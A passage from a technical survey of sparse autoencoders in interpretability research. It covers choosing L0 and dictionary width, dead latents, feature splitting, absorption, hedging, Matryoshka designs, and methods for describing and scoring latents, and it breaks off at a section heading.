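Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an autoencoder's L0 has to match the number of features that are actually active, and that if L0 is too low, even a perfect dictionary reconstructs inputs less accurately than an incorrect one. Comparing designs over a range of L0 values can instead give the impression that any reasonably low L0 is equally valid.

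Suppose two perpendicular features, d₁ and d₂, each have strength 1 when present. Half the inputs contain only d₁, and the other half contain both, so the true L0 is 1.5. If only one latent can be active per input, the correct dictionary reconstructs d₁ exactly but misses one of the two features in d₁ + d₂, giving an average squared error of 0.5. A dictionary that contains d₁ and the combined direction (d₁ + d₂)/√2 reconstructs every input exactly, but its second latent mixes the two features, and no latent represents d₂ alone.

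Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders on artificial data and found the same effect. One test used five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and the first tended to occur with each of the others. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five correctly. When they started another autoencoder at the correct solution but set L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent while the others were present, those latents picked up a negative component of its direction.

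A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder built from the true directions and held to the same L0. A researcher comparing the two by reconstruction error would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so starting training closer to it does not help.

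Raising L0 from 2 to 11 late in training did not fully repair an autoencoder, but lowering it from 20 to 11 led to the correct features. An autoencoder kept at 18 throughout training also mixed features, although many of its latents were correct.

In a test from *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, TopK recovered far fewer features when too many latents were active. The data contained 128 known features, and a feature counted as recovered if a latent's direction matched it with an alignment of at least 0.9. TopK recovered 126 features (98.4%) with k = 20 active latents, but only 30 (23.4%) with k = 50. These results are reported in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues.

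Chen and colleagues proposed a method that instead controls how often each latent is active across the data. It divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies and adjusts each latent's bias every 50 training steps to move its frequency closer to the group's target. The method recovered all 128 features when the targets covered the features' true frequencies, but only 3.9% of them when the targets did not. It removes the need to choose k but still requires a good guess of how often the features occur.

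Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect evidence of it. When latents mix the same features, their decoder directions become more alike. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was lowest at the true L0. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect known properties also worked best near an L0 of 200.

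Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from a quick search of public autoencoders that many have too low an L0, since values below 100 are common. The evidence from language models is less direct than the evidence from artificial data, where the features were known and perpendicular. For one of the Gemma layers, the similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at high L0.

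A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent and still be uninformative. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary, with latents spread so densely that one of them matches any activation vector. This dictionary would have no reconstruction error and the lowest possible L0, but it would not show which features make up a vector.

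### Limits of a one-pass encoder

None of these rules corrects for overlap between directions. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, the input 2d₁ + 0.5d₂ gave the second latent a reading of −0.5, even though its feature was present. Changing the threshold or the number of active latents can't turn this into the correct value of 0.5, but sparse coding can recover it by searching for the best combination of directions for each input.

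*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls a sparse autoencoder an amortised form of sparse coding, because its encoder replaces the search for an optimal code for each input. The two methods give the same result only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code every time. Researchers call the shortfall the amortisation gap.

Part of this gap comes from the strengths the encoder assigns to the latents it selects. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which builds on work by O'Neill and colleagues, compares an encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a sparse coding method that selects directions and calculates their best strengths. For an autoencoder in which each latent connects to only seven dimensions, a single-step version of the method selected about 82% of the same latents as the encoder. Recalculating the strengths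 lowered the relative error by 0.024 but made encoding 2.6 times slower. With an ordinary dictionary, matching pursuit had to select latents one at a time and was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

A better search may not be enough if the dictionary is wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that, in tests on artificial data, sparse coding recovered the true codes once the vectors had enough dimensions for the number of active features. Autoencoders levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Replacing the encoder with a full search, while keeping the autoencoder's dictionary, did not close the gap to sparse coding with its own dictionary. The main problem in these tests was therefore the autoencoder's learned dictionary.

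Lamsiyah and colleagues also discuss work by Sun and colleagues on encoders that come closer to the best code for each input. They point out that getting closer would not show that the best code contains the features a researcher is looking for. That code is best only for a given dictionary and loss, and the tests with a wrongly set L0 show that the correct features can have a higher loss.

### Scoring latents by direction

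A latent's reading depends on the length of the activation vector as well as its direction. In most modern transformers, each block rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it, so it receives little information about the original length. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) tested how much length matters by swapping either the directions or the lengths of activation vectors between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths did, measured by KL divergence.

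They therefore propose to score each latent mainly by cosine similarity:

s = eᵇ‖x_c‖ᵃ cos(x_c, w) + b_enc

Here x_c is the activation vector minus the decoder bias, w is the latent's encoder direction, and a and b are learned. The score is the ordinary dot product, up to an overall scale, when a = 1, and does not depend on length when a = 0. The autoencoder then applies BatchTopK to the scores as usual.

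A vector of length 10 that has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a latent has a dot product of 3, and one of length 4 with a similarity of 0.7 has a dot product of 2.8, so BatchTopK would rank the first higher. With an exponent of a = 0.26, about the value Naihin and Stambler obtained when all latents shared one exponent, the scores before the scale and bias are about 0.55 and 1.00, so the better-aligned vector ranks higher.

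Naihin and Stambler trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on the language model Qwen3-8B, changing only the scoring rule. At equal L0, the standard and cosine versions all explained about 77% of the variance, but single latents in the cosine versions matched known properties, such as a text's language, much more accurately. The researchers tested this with eight classification tasks, using the single best latent for each. The average accuracy was 0.667 for the standard autoencoder, 0.808 for cosine scoring with one shared exponent, and 0.813 when each latent had its own exponent.

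The cosine latents were not easier to describe in general. A language model judged about 20% of latents interpretable in each of the three versions, and the standard autoencoder was better at detecting sentiment. The standard autoencoder's reconstructions of the longest quarter of activation vectors were 9.5 times too long, so the cosine version's advantage may be smaller over a baseline that handles these vectors better. For example, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* rescales every vector to the same length before training, which should remove much of the effect of length. Naihin and Stambler found smaller gains with TopK than with BatchTopK, and they did not test Gated or JumpReLU autoencoders.

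## Dictionary size, dead latents and concepts that split

A researcher has to choose the total number of latents in the dictionary as well as the number active on each input. A wider dictionary reconstructs activation vectors more accurately and includes latents for rarer concepts. But it takes more compute to train, often contains many latents that never become active, and tends to divide one concept among several latents.

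### How the error falls as latents are added

In 2024, teams at OpenAI and Anthropic trained dictionaries with millions of latents. The largest one in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had 16 million latents and trained on activation vectors from GPT-4 for 40 billion tokens. The OpenAI team also trained smaller TopK autoencoders, which fix the number of active latents k, until their error stopped improving. For n latents, the team fitted this formula:

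error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here the error is the fraction of variance left unexplained. For k = 32, the formula simplifies to about

error = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Each doubling of the dictionary lowers the first term by about 11%. Going from 131,000 latents to about a million lowers the total from 0.42 to 0.36. Raising k from 32 to 128 at a million latents lowers it to 0.28. The formula applies only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

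The second term does not depend on n, so the formula predicts that some error remains at any width. The team suggests that this may be because activation vectors contain unstructured noise, which is much harder to model. This minimum error describes the range they tested and cannot be a strict limit, because the infinitely wide dictionary described earlier would have no error.

The team also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similarly slow improvement on vectors that represent the abstracts of scientific papers. With k = 16, the error was proportional to n^(−0.12) for astronomy and n^(−0.13) for computer science, so doubling the dictionary reduced the error by 8 or 9%.

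A wider dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error at the same k even if its latents are no better. With twice as many latents to choose from, the choice of which ones are active can carry about one extra bit of information per active latent.

The reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how much performance the language model loses. When the OpenAI team replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of the largest autoencoder, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. Yet the same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by setting the activations to zero, so this kind of percentage can make a large loss look small.

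### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To find out which concepts had their own latents, they gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether the description specifically identified the concept.

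The model could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can combine to identify it. In Templeton and colleagues' example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

Concepts that occurred more often in text were much more likely to have their own latent. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million working latents, that frequency was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule,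 a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents.

The frequencies are approximate because the team searched for each name as a separate word, and a search for the element lead also finds the verb. The autoencoders' training text closely resembled the text used to train Claude, so it is unclear whether a concept has to be common in the autoencoder's data, the language model's data, or both.

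### Why latents die and how researchers revive them

A dead latent never, or almost never, activates. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero for 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues found that 2% of the latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about 4.3 times as many working ones.

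Latents die because they learn only from inputs that activate them. If training makes a latent's reading negative on every input, the ReLU always returns zero. Small changes to the latent's weights then don't affect the loss, so gradient descent stops updating them. The same happens under the TopK rule to a latent whose reading is never among the k largest.

Some latents counted as dead may activate, but only rarely. If a latent represents something that occurs once in 100 million tokens, it has about a 90% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million.

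One remedy is resampling, which Bricken and colleagues used in their one-layer study. At several points during training, they looked for activation vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed badly and reset the weights of dead latents to point towards those vectors. Each reset latent then had an input that activated it and an error it could reduce. The OpenAI team resampled four times when training ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small, and few latents were dead at the end.

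The OpenAI team used two other methods for its TopK autoencoders. The first was to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent started out detecting the direction it added to the reconstruction. If the two directions start out unrelated, an active latent is likely to add something that the input does not contain, so training tends to turn it off.

The second method was an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents a task of their own. Let e = x − x̂ be the part of the activation vector that the working latents miss. The autoencoder makes a second reconstruction, ê, from the dead latents with the highest readings, typically 512 of them, and tries to match e. The full loss is

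‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is typically 1/32. The dead latents therefore learn directions that the rest of the dictionary lacks, and some eventually have high enough readings to join the main reconstruction. This adds about 10% to the computation.

Up to 90% of the latents died in the team's tests without these methods, compared with 7% in the 16-million-latent autoencoder trained with them. The two figures come from different autoencoders, but tests on GPT-2 small confirmed that the starting weights and the auxiliary loss caused most of the improvement.

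### The cost of training

A wider dictionary needs more computation for each token and more tokens. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop improving grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary size. Doubling the dictionary therefore took about 57% more tokens, and since each token took about twice the computation, the total roughly tripled. A dictionary ten times as wide would need about 45 times as much computation. The OpenAI team did not have enough compute to train its largest autoencoder until the error stopped improving.

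Templeton and colleagues expect the number of training tokens to grow in proportion to the number of latents if each latent needs a fixed number of examples of its concept. The OpenAI team agrees that the number of tokens cannot grow more slowly than the number of latents forever, because each latent would eventually have almost no tokens to train on.

For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, storing 40 billion activation vectors at two bytes per number would take about 330 terabytes. An autoencoder for this stream with 16 million latents would have about 131 billion encoder and decoder weights, which would take more than 500 gigabytes at four bytes each. Training with Adam also requires storing two running averages for every weight.

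The OpenAI team divided its largest autoencoder into 512 parts across many processors. It also used sparsity to reduce computation, since reconstructing a vector from 32 active latents requires only 32 columns of the decoder. The encoder still has to compute a value for every latent to find out which ones are active, and this step accounted for much of the remaining computation.

### Open collections

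Because training is expensive, many researchers use dictionaries published by others. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, was the first large open collection. It covers every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and selected layers of the 27B version. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several successors, including Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-Scope for the Qwen3 models, and DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2.

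These collections can't be ranked simply by size, because one can contain more dictionaries while another has wider ones. He and colleagues, who work mainly at Alibaba, trained dictionaries for three sizes of Qwen3 on 14 graphics processors. For the smallest model, each dictionary has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. A full set of the wider dictionaries covers three sites in each of the model's 28 layers and has about 5.5 million latents in total, but each dictionary is far smaller than the 34-million-latent one of Templeton and colleagues. When the paper appeared in June 2026, the team planned to release the weights in the following months.

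### Feature splitting

Some latents in a larger dictionary represent concepts that a smaller one missed. Others divide up a concept that the smaller one already covered, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two related latents, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific.

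Splitting lowers the error without making more latents active. Suppose tokens starting with "L" have the vector p + 0.5c if the letter is a capital and p − 0.5c if it is lowercase, where p and c are perpendicular directions of length 1. A single latent along p leaves a squared error of 0.25 on each token. Two latents, one for each kind of token, reconstruct both exactly with only one active at a time. A dictionary with separate latents for p, c and −c is just as accurate but needs two active latents per token.

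*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports this kind of split in a Gemma Scope dictionary, where one latent responded to tokens beginning with "L" and another to tokens beginning with "l". The paper does not treat such splits as a serious problem, because a researcher can find both latents and combine them. For some questions, two latents may be more useful than one.

### Absorption

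A more troublesome kind of splitting occurs when one property implies another. Suppose 10% of tokens have property A and 2% of all tokens have property B, which never occurs without A. For example, A could be "starts with S" and B could be "is the word 'short'".

With a separate latent for each property, tokens with both properties need two active latents, and tokens with only A need one. Together, the two latents add 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.12 to the average L0. But the autoencoder can instead add A's direction to the decoder direction of B's latent. B's latent alone can then reconstruct tokens with both properties, and A's latent can stay inactive on them. The contribution to L0 falls to 0.10, and the reconstruction is equally accurate.

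Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. The latent for A seems to represent A, but it has exceptions that a person would not expect.

Absorption can also develop gradually during training. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the two properties, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues consider these weights:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
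|---|---|---|
| Latent for A | a − δb | a |
| Latent for B | b | b + δa |

On a token with only A, the latents are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is a. On a token with both, they are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)a + b + δa = a + b. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sum of the latents on tokens with both properties falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Each small increase in δ lowers the L1 penalty, so gradient descent moves towards full absorption.

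In this calculation, the second decoder direction can grow longer than 1. Penalising each latent in proportion to the length of its decoder direction, as Templeton and colleagues did, does not remove the incentive for absorption. The penalised sum on tokens with both properties becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. TopK autoencoders have no penalty, but absorption leaves room for another active latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere.

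In a test with four known features, an autoencoder recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent for the first feature stopped responding to inputs that contained both, an effect called absorption. Absorption was partial when the first feature's strength varied. With both features at strength 1, the first feature's latent had a value of 0.22, and when the first feature's strength fell to 0.75, the latent turned off. Some absorption remained even when the second feature appeared without the first in 5% of its occurrences.

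### The first-letter experiments

Spelling is a good test in real language models because the correct answer is known for every token. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by worked examples, and recorded the model's activation vectors on the word being spelled. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property from activation vectors. They then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction.

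None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries tested had latents that detected first letters as well as the probes did. When L0 was low, the latents were usually right when active but missed many examples. When L0 was high, they missed fewer examples but were more often active on the wrong tokens.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where F1 combines the share of activations that are correct with the share of examples found, and 1 is perfect. The latent did not activate on "short", although the probe detected its first letter and the model could spell the word. A different latent, which responded to variants of "short", activated instead.

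The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on this word as the main latent was on others, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero harmed the model's ability to identify the letter far more than removing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent. The first-letter information had therefore moved into the "short" latent.

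Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by later layers the model has copied the information about the letter to another token.

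Tuning L0 and width reduced absorption but never eliminated it. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive latent is therefore not evidence that the corresponding information is absent. This matters especially for uses such as monitoring a model for deception, where a missed case could be serious.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary has less absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few latents for its features, a latent for one feature also picks up part of the directions of features correlated with it.

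The simplest case has two perpendicular features, A and B, and a single latent. A occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with B on 10%, and B never occurs alone. Ideally, the latent would represent A and ignore B. Its average squared error on inputs that contain A would then be 0.25, because a quarter of those inputs also contain B, which the latent would miss.

The direction with the lowest error is the first principal direction of these inputs, computed without centring. It contains about 0.3 units of b for every unit of a, and its average error is about 0.17. The latent reconstructs inputs with only A slightly less accurately and inputs with both properties much more accurately. A stronger L1 penalty does not correct this, because the latent is active on the same inputs either way.

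If B tends to be absent when A is present, the latent gains a negative component of B's direction instead. Earlier tests showed similar mixing when L0 was too low, but here the cause is too few latents in total.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Limit on active latents | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few for all the features |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other, at least usually | Any correlation |
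| Effect on the latent for A | Silent on some inputs with A | Direction includes part of B |
| More severe in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They compared the change in the old latents with the change in an autoencoder given the same extra training without new latents, and subtracted the amount expected from random directions.

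In tests on Gemma-2-2b with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far more severe at 4,096 latents and below, but even the widest dictionary had some. In one example, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed the most in the new one's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

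Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent absorption by training several dictionary sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arrange the latents in a fixed order and require each of several prefixes to reconstruct the input by itself. If the prefixes contain the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, the loss is

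‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖²

where each x̂ uses only the latents in that prefix. The first latents contribute to every term, so they tend to learn common, general features. The researchers can fix the prefix sizes in advance or choose them at random for each batch.

Suppose the latent for A is in the first prefix and the latent for B is not. On a token with both properties, the first prefix has an error of 1 if the latent for A is active and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption therefore increases the first term, even though it does not change the full dictionary's reconstruction.

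*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this design tends to be best or close to best at detecting known properties with a few latents, removing a chosen concept, and removing misleading correlations. These results improve or stay stable as the dictionary grows. The paper adds that the general latents may still differ between training runs and L0 values.

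The design also reduces accuracy. An ordinary autoencoder minimises only the error of the full dictionary, so adding other goals cannot lower the minimum error it can reach. The short prefixes are also narrow dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the method exchanges one problem for the other.

Hedging adds part of the specific feature's direction to the encoder of a general latent, while absorption subtracts it. Giving the short prefixes less weight in the loss can therefore make the two effects partly cancel. In an artificial example with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave almost the correct dictionary.

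Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b with five prefixes, the largest containing 32,768 latents, and repeated each setting ten times. Results were best on several tests when each prefix had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This setting beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka autoencoders at detecting properties with a few latents, and absorption remained low. On one test of removing misleading correlations, more weight on the short prefixes worked better, which they could not fully explain. They also found cases where no single weight could cancel both effects for every latent.

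### Is there a correct dictionary size?

The OpenAI team found that the error fell smoothly as the dictionary grew wider, with no point at which it stopped falling. We might expect such a point if the network had a fixed list of features and each one needed a single latent. The result does not rule out a fixed list, because a list with many rare features could produce the same curve. The most common features would get latents first, and each further increase in width would add rarer ones that contribute less to the average error.

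Even the latents of a wide dictionary may be divisible into smaller parts. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work in which Bussmann and others trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a latent for "Einstein" into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Whether "Einstein" or its parts are the better units depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

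Wider dictionaries do not always preserve the model's behaviour better. He and colleagues found that, at the same L0, dictionaries for attention outputs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently than those with 16,000. They suggested splitting and absorption as possible reasons but did not test this.

The right dictionary size therefore depends on the purpose. A few thousand latents may be enough to study broad topics, while finding a feature for one London borough may require tens of millions. A Matryoshka autoencoder offers several levels of detail at once, but researchers still have to choose the sizes and weights of its prefixes.

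## Describing a latent and testing it by intervention

A sparse autoencoder gives each latent a value on every token, most of them zero, but does not label what the latent represents. To support a claim such as "this latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge", a researcher has to find out when the latent is active, whether a description of it predicts when it will be active on new text, and whether changing its value changes what the network does.

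### Reading examples from the whole range

Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in their largest dictionary. They ran public text collections through Claude 3 Sonnet and looked at the passages that activated the latent most strongly. They also divided the range from zero to the latent's maximum activation into equal intervals and drew random passages from each.

The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. Someone who looked only at the top examples would have missed these weaker activations. If a latent is active on 10,000 tokens, its top 20 examples cover only 0.2% of them.

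Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the latent is active, and sensitivity is how reliably the latent is active when the concept is present. The latent for "starts with S" in the previous section was quite specific but not fully sensitive, because it did not activate on "short".

To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 activations of the bridge latent from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it fits the activating text cleanly). Strong activations consistently scored high, and weak ones scored lower. Weak activations may score lower because the network uses them to represent uncertainty or loosely related ideas, because the autoencoder separated the features imperfectly, or because the description is slightly wrong. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

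Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of text about the concept, chosen without looking at the latent. Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to collect one at scale. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. For every sentence, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent. It therefore does not depend on the English name, but a handful of sentences is too few to estimate how often it fails to activate on text about the bridge.

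Researchers can also write their own inputs to rule out alternative descriptions. Another latent in the study was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It was not specific to Python, because it was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid function inputs, so the team described it as a latent for errors in code.

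Inspecting a latent can show that its activity correlates with some property of the text, but not that the network uses the latent's direction. The latent could activate every time that property appears and still have no effect on the output.

### Automated descriptions and simulation scoring

Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the usual procedure for neurons. GPT-4 reads passages together with a neuron's activations and writes a short description. It then reads the description and a set of passages without activations, and predicts the activation on each token. This second step is called simulation. The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

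r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²)

The sums run over all tokens t, and ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real values, and a score near 0 means the predictions carry almost no information about the real values.

This procedure produced the low scores for GPT-2's neurons mentioned in the first section, although OpenAI, where the team worked, reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. Templeton and colleagues later used the same approach to score latents.

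The result depends heavily on which passages the test includes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Suppose a test has 100 tokens and the latent is active at strength 1 on ten of them, five after "don't" and five after "won't". The table gives the simulation score for two versions of the test, one with no other uses of "stop" and one with ten.

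| Description | No other uses of "stop" | Ten other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 |
| "stop" | 1 | 0.67 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Simulation scoring tends to favour descriptions of a latent that are too broad. Researchers often test a description on a mix of random passages and the passages that activate the latent most strongly. Random text contains few near misses, which are passages that fit an overly broad description but don't activate the latent. Without near misses, the test penalises a description that is too narrow but can't distinguish one that is too broad from the correct one.

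### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) treats a description as a way to sort text into passages that activate the latent and passages that don't. A latent is zero on nearly all text, so predicting whether it is active matters more than predicting exactly how strongly it activates.

In detection, a language model reads the description and predicts whether each passage as a whole activates the latent. In fuzzing, the model checks whether marked tokens in each passage fit the description. Detection doesn't test whether the description identifies the right token. Fuzzing can give a high score to a description that names the right tokens but omits the context they need to activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

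They also tested a cheaper method, embedding scoring, in which a small model turns the description and the passages into vectors. The score is high if activating passages lie closer to the description than other passages do. The table compares the estimated costs of scoring with 100 passages per latent, using Llama 3.1 70B for all methods except embedding. The last column shows how each method's scores correlate by rank with human ratings of 81 descriptions.

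| Method | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

The choice of examples affects both a latent's description and the description's score. When Paulo and colleagues showed the describing model only the strongest activations, it wrote concise descriptions that excluded non-activating text well but did not cover many weaker activations. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths gave descriptions with wider coverage, though some were too vague to be useful. A test that used only the strongest activations would not have shown this difference.

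A scorer may not even need to read the description to get a high score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 latents from GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Each activating passage was a 17-token window around the latent's strongest activation, which fell on the middle token 91.3% of the time. In non-activating passages, the marks almost never fell on the middle token.

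A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark therefore reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating passages, so guessing scores 0.5. The stored tests did not include the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the website's code and infer which version the website had used. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on this reconstruction, and it scored 0.969.

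The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Even so, a high score on these tests is weak evidence about the description. Chen proposes comparing each score with that of the best rule that ignores the description, and with the score for a description taken from another latent. When Chen cut passages at random positions, a commercial model's simulation score averaged 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions did carry information.

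### One description for many latents

A description can predict a latent's activity accurately without distinguishing that latent from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked at labels that experts had written for 722 latents from two language models. The experts used 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 latents in 18 layers. Some of their notes recorded differences that the short labels left out, such as one latent being active mainly in algebra.

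Part of this repetition is harmless, because two models, or two layers of one model, may each represent plural nouns. McCann also counted identical labels instead of testing whether each label fitted the other latents equally well, and did not examine labels written by language models. But the usual scores would not show the problem, because they are calculated for each latent separately.

McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a latent with others that are active on similar text. A language model reads the target latent's description and two passages, one that activates only the target and one that activates only a similar latent, and must assign a higher probability of activation to the first. A description that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. The full procedure would take roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, and McCann has not tested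 it on a large dictionary.

### Scoring latents without descriptions

A low score can mean that a latent has no clear meaning or that the describing model failed to find it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a study from EleutherAI, avoids this ambiguity by working directly with the examples, without descriptions. In intruder detection, a person or a language model sees several passages that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. A second method uses a small embedding model to test whether activating passages are more similar to each other than to non-activating ones.

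Text that strongly activated a latent was easier to distinguish from non-activating text than text that weakly activated it, as Templeton and colleagues had found with their ratings. Across 56 latents, the embedding method's scores correlated with the other scores at 0.46 to 0.58, so the methods agree only moderately.

A high score shows that the passages have something recognisable in common, but it does not show what that is or whether the network uses it. The experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested that even random directions can pass such a test. Description scores can also be high for autoencoders fitted to untrained networks.

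### Describing what a latent does to the output

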